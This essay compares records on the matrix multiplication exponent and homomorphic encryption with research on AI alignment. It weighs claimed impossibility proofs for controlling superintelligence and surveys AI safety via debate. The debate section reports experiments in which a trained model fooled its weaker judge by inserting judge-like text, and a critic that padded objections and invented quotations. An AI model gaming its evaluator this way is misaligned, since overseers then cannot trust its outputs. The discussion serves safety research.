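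The argument needs a new rule for adding up matrix multiplications that share one of their matrices, whereas users of the laser method had to delete parts of the calculation to separate such multiplications. Doğan and colleagues also applied this rule to a calculation that Strassen published in 1987. Strassen's calculation combines two small products and needs four multiplications in the long run, while computing them separately takes six. The rule gives 6^(ω/3) ≤ 4, so ω is at most 2.3212. This bound is lower than every record set with Coppersmith and Winograd's calculation over 36 years. The lack of this one rule was therefore enough to keep the best known bound on the exponent near 2.37 for most of that time.

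Outside researchers soon confirmed OpenAI's proof, which covered matrices of complex numbers, and proved the same bound for every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Shpilka (2026) wrote out an algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

On 22 October, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that no combination of the proof's ingredients, under the rules they specified, gives an exponent below 9/4. At that point nobody could tell whether this new barrier was only the limit of another method, as 2.3078 was, or the limit of the problem.

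Three days later, Fortnow and Gasarch, in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), suggested judging whether a result is optimal by how neat its number is. They thought an exponent of 2.371177 was too ugly to be the true value, while 2.25 was pretty enough. Their second example shows how unreliable this test is. In 1971 Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that a computer can multiply two n-digit binary numbers in about n log n steps, and in 2019 Harvey and van der Hoeven found a method that does. OpenAI has since beaten that bound by a tiny power of log n, although it had looked final. The similar bound for the fast Fourier transform, which dates from the 1960s, also turned out not to be optimal.

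### The lower bound

Before November 2026, the best lower bounds for matrix multiplication were constant multiples of n², such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², which did not rule out any exponent from 2 upwards. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), OpenAI proved on 24 November that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. For n = 1,000 this is 2.8 million, slightly more than Bläser's 2.5 million. For n = 1,000,000 it is about six times Bläser's figure, and the ratio keeps growing with n.

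The proof is by contradiction. If a method beat 9/4 by some fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Enough rounds would make these networks smaller than a separate theorem allows.

The result covers methods that do arithmetic on the matrices' entries. Fortnow and Gasarch note in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that an exponent of 2 is still possible in principle for Boolean circuits, which work on the individual bits. Gasarch writes that he had been ready to believe 9/4 was optimal if nobody improved it within about a month, but that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. He compares this with angle trisection, which people "knew" was impossible long before they had any idea what a proof of impossibility would look like.

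Over the decades, Aaronson had often heard people in the field express extreme confidence that the exponent was 2. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had no strong argument for a higher value either. When he heard the news, he was glad that his scepticism had been vindicated.

His reason for doubt was good, and anyone could have given it before 2026. Nobody had improved on the easy proof that the exponent is at least 2, but lower bounds are so hard to prove that this would probably have been the case whatever the true value was. The lack of a better bound was therefore only weak evidence that the exponent was 2, and much of the remaining case was aesthetic.

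The trend in the records was no better a guide. Between 1969 and 1990 the exponent fell by about 0.02 a year, and extending that line would have predicted that it would reach 2, which is impossible, in about 2008. Between 1990 and August 2026 it fell by about 0.00012 a year, and at that rate 9/4 was a thousand years away, even though it was achievable.

The barriers were correct, but they only limited methods. The laser method would have failed to reach 2 whether or not 2 was attainable, so decades of unsuccessful work with it gave almost no evidence either way. The barriers were useful because they gave researchers reason to stop refining the method and look for a new starting calculation or a new rule.

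### Signs from strongest to weakest

1. *A proof that nothing meets the requirements.* This settles the problem as the proof states it, so a researcher should compare its assumptions with the actual need. Someone who multiplies matrices of 0s and 1s by manipulating bits has to notice that OpenAI's lower bound covers only arithmetic.

2. *A reduction from an impossible problem.* This means showing that any solution would also solve a problem that has none, such as the halting problem. It is as conclusive as a direct proof, and often much easier to find. A reduction from a problem that is merely believed to be hard is weaker. Theorists had derived many lower bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and in October 2026 those bounds lost their support all at once. As with the NP-hard control problems, it may also say little about the cases that arise in practice, and Fortnow and Gasarch,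 in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), treat it as a starting point for trying other approaches.

3. *Barriers to several unrelated methods.* By 2018 theorists had proved that the laser method could not reach exponent 2 from its best starting calculations, and that a different approach based on the algebra of groups could not reach it with a large class of groups. In hindsight both results pointed the right way. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams had shown that the two approaches were special cases of one general method, so the barriers were less independent than they looked. It also matters what the methods were for. The barriers to P versus NP limit ways of proving an answer, and they would exist whichever answer is true.

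4. *Repeated failure at one step.* In 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied why the known formulas for equations of degree three and four work. Each reduces the equation to one of lower degree, but the same procedure turns an equation of degree five into one of degree six. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no general formula of this kind exists for degree five. The obstacle had been in the problem, and studying it led towards the proof. In matrix multiplication, users of the laser method also kept losing efficiency at one step, where they separated overlapping products, but there a new rule removed the loss. A researcher who sees this sign should write the difficult step down as a problem of its own, and put some effort into proving that it cannot be done.

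5. *Shrinking gains.* Improvements get smaller when a method approaches its own limit, and also when it approaches the limit of the problem. Without a lower bound, the records alone cannot show which of these is happening. They are a reason to try a different method, but hardly a reason to give up on the problem.

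## Judging claims that alignment is provably impossible

Several authors have published what they present as proofs that alignment has no solution. A valid proof that applied to the systems people want to build would outweigh any number of failed searches. But each proof concerns a mathematical model, so a reader has to work out what it rules out in practice. Five questions help:

1. Does the theorem cover every system, or only some that people could choose not to build?
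2. Does it rule out approximate success, or only perfect success?
3. Does the cost it establishes arise in typical cases, or only in the worst case?
4. Do its definitions of words such as "safe" and "control" match what people need?
5. Would the same argument rule out something that already exists? If so, it contains a mistake or its conclusion is weaker than it sounds.

### Rice's theorem and a sorting program

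Many of the arguments rest on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, not on its code. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. "Sorts every list correctly" is one such property, so nobody can write a checker that recognises all correct sorting programs and rejects all others.

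Yet we can prove that a particular sorting program is correct. Insertion sort takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each into a second list, just before the first larger item there, or at the end if no item is larger. After the first step, the second list is in order because it has only one item. If it is in order before a later step, it is still in order afterward, because the new item goes after every item that is no larger and before every item that is larger. When the items run out, the program stops and the whole list is sorted.

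This short proof covers infinitely many lists. It doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because a programmer, like the maker of a calculator, can choose one program that is easy to check.

A checker can also be reliable without deciding every case. Suppose it approves a program only if the programmer supplies a proof it can verify line by line. It will never approve a faulty program, but it will reject some correct ones, including some for which no proof exists.

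### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to a machine far more intelligent than any person. It shows that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. The proof works like the one about recognising calculators, with a harmful operation in place of the arithmetic.

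To extend this to superintelligence, they assume that the machine can run any program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one explicitly harmful operation. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. No strategy can always predict harm, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

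Under this definition, the strategy must let every harmless action through. A more cautious strategy could block every action it had not proved harmless within an hour. It would block some harmless actions too, but the theorem gives no estimate of how many, and a machine rarely allowed to act might still be useful. The theorem also doesn't apply to a machine that must stop after a fixed number of steps, because running it for that long shows what it does.

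Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the same limits apply to phones. Nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that launches missiles, but people open apps every day and have good reason to be confident that it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence. The doubt is reasonable, but it is based on the machine's intelligence, and the theorem applies equally to machines with none. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But an ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and much of what it does is predictable.

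Engineers already prove that some safety-critical programs are correct, for example in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this approach because a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and would take the state of the world as its input. The language is not an obstacle, since a programmer can write insertion sort in any such language and prove it correct. The input is a much harder problem, because a proof needs a mathematical definition of harm, and nobody has one that covers the whole world.

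To illustrate how hard prediction can be, they pointed to Turing machines with only five working states. At the time, about 40 of these machines were unresolved. Experts believed they run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished determining whether each five-state machine stops when it starts on a blank tape. This was possible even though no algorithm can do the same for machines of every size.

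In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose building systems only from a finite set of operations proved to be aligned, and requiring every system to reach a final state after finitely many steps. Alignment would then come from the system's architecture, much as the correctness of insertion sort comes from repeating one correct step.

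This works only for properties that still hold when operations are combined. If no single operation can overdraw a bank account, no sequence of them can. But reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be harmless, while doing both in that order can leak the file. The proposal also needs what Melo and colleagues call a judge function, which captures human values and preferences, and nobody knows how to write one. They have an answer to the undecidability objection, but it is unknown whether systems of this kind could match the abilities of large neural networks.

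### What a survey of impossibility results found

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than 40 results from fields including logic, control theory, economics and AI safety. They conclude that results such as Rice's theorem rule out a 100% guarantee of safety, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". They leave open how high a probability would be enough.

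The claims in their list that sound most alarming tend to have the weakest proofs. The list marks as not fully rigorous the proofs that superhuman AI is unpredictable and that AI is uncontrollable, and it marks as unproved the claim that an AI's decisions cannot be explained.

Yampolskiy himself had argued that AI is uncontrollable. His proof concerns *explicit control*, in which an AI carries out orders literally, and it relies on a paradox of self-reference, as in the order "disobey this order", which nobody can carry out. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the proof applies just as well to controlling people, or even oneself. Employers manage their staff well enough although such orders exist, so nobody needs this kind of perfect control. Brcic and Yampolskiy call for research on other kinds of control, such as an AI that works out the intention behind an order.

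Some results in the survey hold even if we don't demand perfection. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that nobody can work out what a person wants from behaviour alone, even by preferring the simplest explanation. Someone who always takes the long way home may enjoy the walk or may not know the shortcut, and watching more of these walks won't show which. An AI that learns values from behaviour therefore needs some assumption about how people make plans and mistakes. Another result is that an AI learning from a reward signal that may be wrong cannot reliably correct for the errors without further assumptions. With some assumptions, it can do so by checking the reward against enough other sources. Results like these help researchers by identifying information that a working method must have.

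### Yao's arguments from cost and scarcity

A neural network usually performs a fixed number of steps for each output. If its inputs and outputs also have limited length, its behaviour is decidable in principle, because somebody could try every input. In practice there are too many inputs to try, and *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) bases its argument on computational limits of this kind.

One of his theorems concerns a system that can compute any yes-or-no function of an input of m bits. He proves that verifying its safety is as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for all values of its m variables, which no polynomial-time method can do unless P = NP. In the proof, he turns such a formula into a system that acts safely on inputs where the formula is true and unsafely where it is false. The system is therefore safe on every input only if the formula is always true.

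If the formula is false in just one case, the system fails on one input in 2ᵐ, so the proof covers only error tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ. Yao expects society to demand a failure rate of at most one in a billion (10⁻⁹). With 29-bit inputs, 2⁻²⁹ is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ and the theorem applies, but a computer can try all 537 million inputs. With 30-bit inputs, 2⁻³⁰ is about 0.93 × 10⁻⁹, and the theorem no longer covers that tolerance. The intractable region shrinks as m grows, although Yao writes that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within it for any sufficiently complex system.

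For a larger system, a developer could test random inputs instead. After 3 billion tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion. This assumes that testers can recognise a failure and that the tests resemble real use. Yao argues that such average-case evidence is not enough, because a capable system with the wrong goals would look for rare cases to exploit and might behave well only while people were testing it. The objection is serious, but it doesn't follow from the complexity theorem.

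He also claims that safe networks have *measure zero*, meaning they occupy no volume in the space of possible parameter settings. But his proof treats a network's safety margin as a continuous function of its parameters. If the standard requires a margin of 0.01 and some network has 0.02, then any small enough change to its parameters keeps the margin above 0.01. The safe networks around it therefore fill a volume, and the proof fails. In his own experiment, which used a looser definition of safety, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies were safe.

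He also argues that safe systems are extremely rare, because he assumes that only one of all possible behaviours is safe. The same reasoning would suggest that nobody could build a circuit that does addition. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has to produce one particular table of answers out of 2⁵⁸⁹⁸²⁴ possible tables, yet ordinary calculators contain such circuits. Engineers can build them because they don't pick circuits at random, and training doesn't pick networks at random either.

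His point about rare disasters is stronger. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event, a developer needs about 3 million independent examples. Developers can stage only the disasters they have thought of.

A second paper by Yao, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), considers families of networks that can imitate any continuous function if they are large enough. It argues that nearly all such functions are full of "catastrophes", points where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, and that useful networks must therefore be full of them too. But a family that can imitate dangerous functions also contains networks that compute harmless ones. Similarly, most programs aren't viruses, even though programmers can write a virus in any general-purpose language.

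His figures also include points where the output doesn't jump. The common ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. Yao counts the switch at zero as a catastrophic boundary, but only the slope changes abruptly there. Moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.01. His formula for the largest safe network gives a limit of 0.000028 parameters, so even a one-parameter network that halves its input would count as unsafe.

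The paper's best evidence is experimental. Researchers have found that tiny changes to an input can cause serious errors in many kinds of network. These altered inputs are called *adversarial examples*. They are a good reason not to rely on current networks where someone may be trying to make them fail, but they don't show that every possible network has the same weakness.

### The cost of agreeing on values

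In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026, first posted in 2025) asks how the resources needed for alignment grow. His "barriers" are lower bounds that apply to every method. In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives. They agree when, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

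He proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, N agents with M objectives must exchange at least about M × N² × log(1/ε) bits however they communicate, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. With 10 objectives, 5 agents and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 2,500 bits if we ignore a constant factor, which is roughly 300 letters of text. A million objectives would take about 31 megabytes. The amount of communication becomes impractical only when the number of objectives is astronomical. This would happen, for example, if every possible situation needed its own objective, because a hundred yes-or-no features can describe about 10³⁰ situations.

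Two further bounds depend on the number of situations, D, even when there are few objectives. One grows in proportion to D but applies only to agents that reconcile their beliefs in a particular way and change them gradually. The other applies to agents that have limited computing power and learn by sampling. Nayebi constructs a case in which two agents' beliefs differ so slightly that finding the difference takes a number of samples exponential in D. He concludes that in large enough spaces, *reward hacking*, in which an AI scores well in ways its designers did not intend, is inevitable in some situations. Both bounds are for the worst case and don't establish how hard a typical case is.

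He also gives algorithms that reach agreement, so the problem as he defines it is solvable. For two agents with limited computing power and very loose tolerances, the upper bound on the number of steps one algorithm needs is about 19 trillion digits long. A different algorithm might need far fewer steps.

Agreement on expected scores is also neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A person and an AI can agree on something false, and a machine such as a lift can be safe without having any beliefs. Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of objectives that nearly everyone accepts, such as allowing people to correct the system or shut it down, and concentrating checks on the situations where failure would do the most harm. He describes his results as grounds for cautious optimism.

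### The sceptics' case without undecidability

Sceptics about alignment don't need these theorems to make their case. Someone who could always predict a chess program's next move could play as well as the program. Even a weak player can predict that the program will win, but only because the player knows its goal and the rules limit what it can do. People may not know the goals of a general AI system more capable than its makers, or what limits its actions. They also cannot safely find out by letting it fail if one failure could be irreversible.

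Risk also accumulates over time. A system with a 1% chance of irreversible failure each year has a 63% chance of failing within a century. To have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years without one, its yearly risk has to stay below about 1 in 9,500. Showing this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take more than 28,000 years of operation without a failure. A million copies could accumulate that much experience in under two weeks, but copies of one model may all fail for the same reason. Their record would also be poor evidence about a more capable successor.

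The argument does not obviously rule out anything that exists. Patients rely on surgeons who know far more than they do, but other surgeons can check the work. Nobody has yet kept something much more capable than every person under control for a long time.

The argument is still about risk, and its conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying high. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the total risk over all future time is only about 14%. People also don't have to predict a system far ahead if they can correct it as they go. A thermostat keeps a house warm without forecasting the weather, and the X-29's controller kept an unstable aircraft in the air by reacting faster than errors could grow. Sceptics can answer that a more capable system might act too fast for its overseers, or hide its mistakes from them as the tampered camera does in the diamond example. The dispute then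 depends on whether people can still notice and correct errors in time, which no current theorem settles.

### What would follow if the sceptics were right

If the sceptics are right, researchers would have to give up on making ever more capable systems permanently safe, as geometers gave up on trisecting every angle with ruler and compass. They could still work on systems with limited abilities, limited running time or actions that people can reverse. Brcic and Yampolskiy recommend keeping people involved and giving them a way to undo what a system does. Making present systems more reliable would still be valuable, because the sceptics' argument concerns much more capable ones. Theorists could also try to turn the argument into a theorem by specifying how large the gap in ability is, how long the system runs, and how its overseers can intervene. Such a theorem would show which systems are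 still worth trying to make safe.

Yao describes three options for society: limit what AI can do, accept a risk that nobody can verify, or find a new approach to safety. If the sceptics were right, neither a new approach nor the safety requirements of a licence could make systems above some level of ability safe. Governments would have to prevent people from building those systems or accept the risk. Alfonseca and colleagues note that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it is superintelligent. A regulator could instead limit something measurable before training starts, such as computing power, and set the limit low enough to allow for error.

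The limit would have to bind every developer, since one who ignored it could endanger everyone, and it would have to last. A ban with a 1% chance of breaking down each year has a 63% chance of failing within a century, the same as the AI system in the sceptics' argument. A government that accepted the sceptics' case would therefore still have reason to fund work on making such systems less dangerous, in case somebody builds one.

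## Judging whether a partial result is progress

No theorem has settled whether alignment has a solution, so what researchers mostly produce is partial results, meaning solutions to a weaker, smaller or more special version of the problem. Some of these bring a full solution nearer. Others only improve an easier problem, like the small gains on the matrix multiplication exponent between 1990 and August 2026, which all came from a method that could not reach the goal. Three tests help to tell them apart:

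1. *Obstacle.* Does the result remove an obstacle that every solution must pass?
2. *Assumptions.* Can researchers weaken its assumptions step by step, or does it collapse as soon as one of them becomes more realistic?
3. *Fallback value.* Would the result be useful if the full problem proved unsolvable?

Fallback value is no evidence that a solution is near, but it makes the work a safer bet.

### One operation is not enough

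Computers normally have to decrypt data before processing them. In *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms* (1978), Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos argued that this limitation comes from the choice of encryption function, and that functions without it probably exist. With such a function, a hospital could have an outside company analyse its records without letting the company read them.

RSA already allowed one operation on encrypted numbers, multiplication. It encrypts a number m as the remainder of mᵉ after division by N, and Wong shows that multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their product, because xᵉ·mᵉ = (xm)ᵉ. With the toy values e = 3 and N = 33, 2 is encrypted as 8 and 4 as 31. Multiplying 8 by 31 gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 after division by 33, and 17 is also the encryption of 8, the product of 2 and 4.

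Goldwasser and Micali's scheme allows a kind of addition instead. In the earlier example with n = 77, both 24 and 54 stand for a 1. Dividing their product by 77 leaves a remainder of 64, which stands for a 0, because 1 + 1 is even.

Any program can run as a circuit of logic gates. Gentry points out in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* that addition and multiplication can replace these gates, as in arithmetization, so a scheme that can do both without limit on encrypted data can compute anything. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme can only add, so a computer can use it to compute whether the number of yes votes is odd, but not whether two particular people both voted yes, because that requires multiplication. Using one scheme to add and another to multiply doesn't solve this, because moving a number between them generally means decrypting it.

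A faster or safer additive scheme therefore failed the obstacle test, because the difficulty was supporting both addition and multiplication on the same encrypted data. Secure additive schemes were also hard to build. Rivest and colleagues had proposed four, and in *On Privacy Homomorphisms*, Brickell and Yacobi broke two of them using only encrypted messages and the other two using some messages whose contents they knew. Secure additive schemes still have fallback value, for example in adding up encrypted votes.

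The problem also needed a success condition that excluded trivial solutions. A company could "compute" on encrypted data by sending the data back with a note describing the calculation, leaving the owner to decrypt the data and do the calculation. To exclude this, Gentry requires that decrypting the result take no more work than decrypting a fresh message, however long the calculation was.

### Noise and bootstrapping

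Later schemes could both add and multiply, but only a limited number of times. Gentry illustrates the limit with a simple scheme that he developed with Marten van Dijk, Shai Halevi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a small number, the *noise*, that is even for a 0 and odd for a 1, and adds a random multiple of p. To decrypt, the receiver checks whether the distance from the result to the nearest multiple of p is even or odd.

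Adding two encrypted bits adds their noise, and multiplying the bits multiplies the noise. Suppose the secret key p is 1,001 and several encrypted 1s each have noise 5. The product of three has noise 125, which is odd, so it correctly decrypts to 1. The product of four has noise 625, which is more than half of p. The nearest multiple of p is then 376 away on the other side, and 376 is even, so the receiver wrongly gets 0. With 100-bit noise and a 10,000-bit key, a computer can safely multiply about 99 fresh ciphertexts, and a longer key raises this limit without removing it.

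Decryption removes noise but requires the secret key. In 2009 Gentry found a way to let the company decrypt without learning anything. The owner supplies the secret key in encrypted form, and the company runs the decryption program on encrypted data. The output is a new encryption of the same bit. If the old ciphertext could still be decrypted correctly, the new one's noise comes only from running the decryption program, no matter how noisy the old one was.

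Gentry compares computing on encrypted data to a jeweller whose workers assemble rings inside locked gloveboxes, with gloves that stiffen after a minute. When the gloves stiffen, a worker puts the box inside a new one containing the old box's key, unlocks the old box there and carries on. This works only if unlocking takes less than a minute. Likewise, the encryption scheme must be able to run its own decryption program and still have room for one more operation. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices*, Gentry calls such a scheme *bootstrappable* and proves that it is enough to compute anything, because whoever runs the computation can refresh the data after every operation.

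With bootstrapping, researchers needed a scheme that could run one particular program rather than every program. Gentry's first lattice scheme could not quite run that program, and he fixed this by having the sender do part of the decryption in advance.

Before 2009, raising the number of possible multiplications from 10 to 20 would have seemed like progress only on an easier problem. After Gentry showed there was a threshold, the same gain could bring a full solution nearer. The value of a partial result can therefore depend on a theorem that nobody has proved yet, so a researcher who applies the obstacle test too early may reject useful work.

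It is also hard to know which obstacles *every* solution must overcome. A semantically secure fully homomorphic encryption scheme has to use randomness, but nobody has proved that it needs noise. *Computing on the edge of chaos*, a survey by Craig Gentry, says only that all the schemes known at the time used noise.

The result clearly passed the assumptions test. Two years later, Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption without Bootstrapping*, presented faster schemes that rely on weaker hardness assumptions. The schemes avoid bootstrapping if the designer fixes in advance how many layers of operations the calculation can have.

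### AI safety via debate

People who train an AI system need to reward good answers, even to questions they cannot answer themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue in short turns before a human judge, who picks the winner. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that an express service takes two weeks. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

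Irving and colleagues supported debate with a theorem in which a polynomial-time program replaces the judge. Such a program can handle only problems in NP by checking single answers. If it judges a debate between perfect players, it can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory.

For example, suppose Alice miscounts the primes up to a trillion. She must also give the count for each half of the range, and at least one of these is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice divides that half in two, and after about 40 rounds the judge only has to check whether one number is prime. But Bob must always know which half contains an error, and the theorem ensures this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

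In 2020 Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others found that this assumption matters in practice. In debates between people about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew contained a mistake but neither could find it, a problem known as *obfuscated arguments*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob can quickly show with a standard test that the number is not prime, but he would have to factor it to say which range contains a factor. The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find a mistake, because many correct arguments look the same.

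*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gave a protocol in which the honest side can win with limited computing power. But the debaters must write out the whole argument, so the argument has to be short enough to write.

### The 2025 theorem

Prover-estimator debate again breaks questions into parts but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim. After d levels, a person checks the last subclaim. Alice gets a reward when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error. If she hides one false subclaim so well that even she can't find it, Bob can give each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false, and she will get very little reward.

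The theorem requires Alice to have an argument that is *ρ-stable*. This means that if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε. Suppose that Alice can answer all the subclaims for a share 1 − γ of questions, and that her argument is ρ-stable for a share 1 − γ. The theorem then has two parts:

- An honest Alice can earn an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on a share 1 − 2γ of questions, whatever Bob does.
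- For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below the share of questions she answers correctly, times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error η.

Alice therefore has a reason to answer correctly. Only the first part requires the argument to be stable. If the argument is unstable, Bob can still defeat a lie, but Alice may lose even when she is honest.

Bob may need a circuit of about q·2³ᑫ·n·d²/η² gates, where q is the number of subclaims, n is the length of the question, and each gate can consult Alice's strategy. The factor q·2³ᑫ is about 1,500 with three subclaims and about 11 billion with ten. The error η must also be small compared with the reward for honesty. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that reward is 1/4,096, so 1/η² must exceed 16 million.

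The theorem shows that such a Bob exists, but not that training would find him. The proof constructs him using a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step. *Computational Complexity Theory*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says an exponential-time procedure is probably unavoidable here. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Bob may lose on some of them.

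The original proof contained an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error. The July 2026 revision connects stability to *fractional block sensitivity*, an older measure of how easily small changes to a function's inputs can change its output.

### Theory in 2026

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then used this connection to design a better protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice states an answer to each subclaim, and Bob calculates the argument's sensitivity. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues there.

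Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If she is lying, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. Bob will hit one of them 26% of the time without reading any paper in advance. If she says that only 50 support it, a single false one may be enough, and his chance drops to 2%. The table assumes that the same kind of argument occurs at five successive levels:

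| Alice's argument | Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim, at worst | Average number of debates to expose a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 99 papers agree | 46% | about 50 |
| 66 of 99 agree | 26% | about 900 |
| 50 of 99 agree | 2% | about 310 million |
| A proof that needs all 99 steps | 1% | about 9.5 billion |

This protocol works for every question, not only on average, and honesty is the best strategy for both players whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that the protocol is close to optimal. If the best way to break up a question has sensitivity ρ at every level, any protocol needs a number of human judgments proportional to ρᵈ. This result assumes that the protocol treats human judgment as a *black box*, which it can question but not look inside.

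Other theorists worked on different parts of the problem. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the judge of a calculation with a million logic gates needs to read only about 23 bits of the debate. But the debaters again have unlimited computing power, so the result reduces the judge's work but does not address obfuscated arguments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single system that proves its answers. It also needs extra conditions, for example that a few wrong human judgments would not change the result.

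### Experiments in 2026

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model only presented its solutions, it learned to fool the judge. 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text written as if by the judge or a critic, and its accuracy later fell. Training a critic alongside the model largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

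The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will fool the judge unless the rules restrict them.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific topics. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer, did not help. This is a real improvement, but guessing between the two answers would have scored 50%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of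 four oversight games in which debate did best, but success in all four declined as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Applying the tests to debate

Debate does best on the assumptions test. In 2018 the debaters needed unlimited computing power. By 2023 they needed only a feasible amount but had to write out the whole argument. The 2025 protocol dropped that requirement but assumed the argument was stable, and the 2026 protocol extended the guarantee from the average question to every question. The lower bound shows that no protocol can do much better on unstable arguments while human judgment is treated as a black box, so that is the next assumption to try to weaken. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can drop it completely, which would be like reading the code of a person's judgment, but they think relaxing it partly might help.

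The new protocols do less well on the obstacle test. Obfuscated arguments threaten any method that breaks hard questions into parts, including iterated amplification, but a solution to alignment might not work that way. The protocols also deal with this problem only for stable arguments. People's systematic mistakes are a more general obstacle. The theorems define the human judge's final answer as correct, so they give no protection against a debater who exploits such mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises another doubt by arguing that an AI's advantage may come less from computing power than from facts it has learned and people haven't, and that theorists should therefore put learning at the centre.

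The work is useful even if nobody can supervise a superhuman system, because developers already use AI judges in training and would benefit from a critic that makes those judges harder to fool. The theory also gives people a reason to distrust arguments that depend on a single uncertain judgment.

Debate in 2026 therefore resembles encryption before bootstrapping, in that it works for a limited class of problems and nobody knows a general step that would remove the limit. AISI's list of open problems suggests one possible step, a theorem for turning unstable arguments into stable ones, much as error correction lets a computer built from unreliable parts give reliable answers. Such a theorem would be compatible with the lower bound, which depends on the best available way of breaking up a question. If somebody proves one, it will show that today's protocols were much closer to a solution than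 they now appear.

### Does tractable work mislead?

One objection to pursuing partial results is that they draw people towards whatever they can solve. Careers and grants depend on finished work, and easier problems produce more of it, so a field can publish steadily without getting closer to its goal. Debate research is a partial example. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics because they could check the answers. But oversight matters most where nobody can check them, and they acknowledge that persuasive falsehoods may be harder to detect in those cases.

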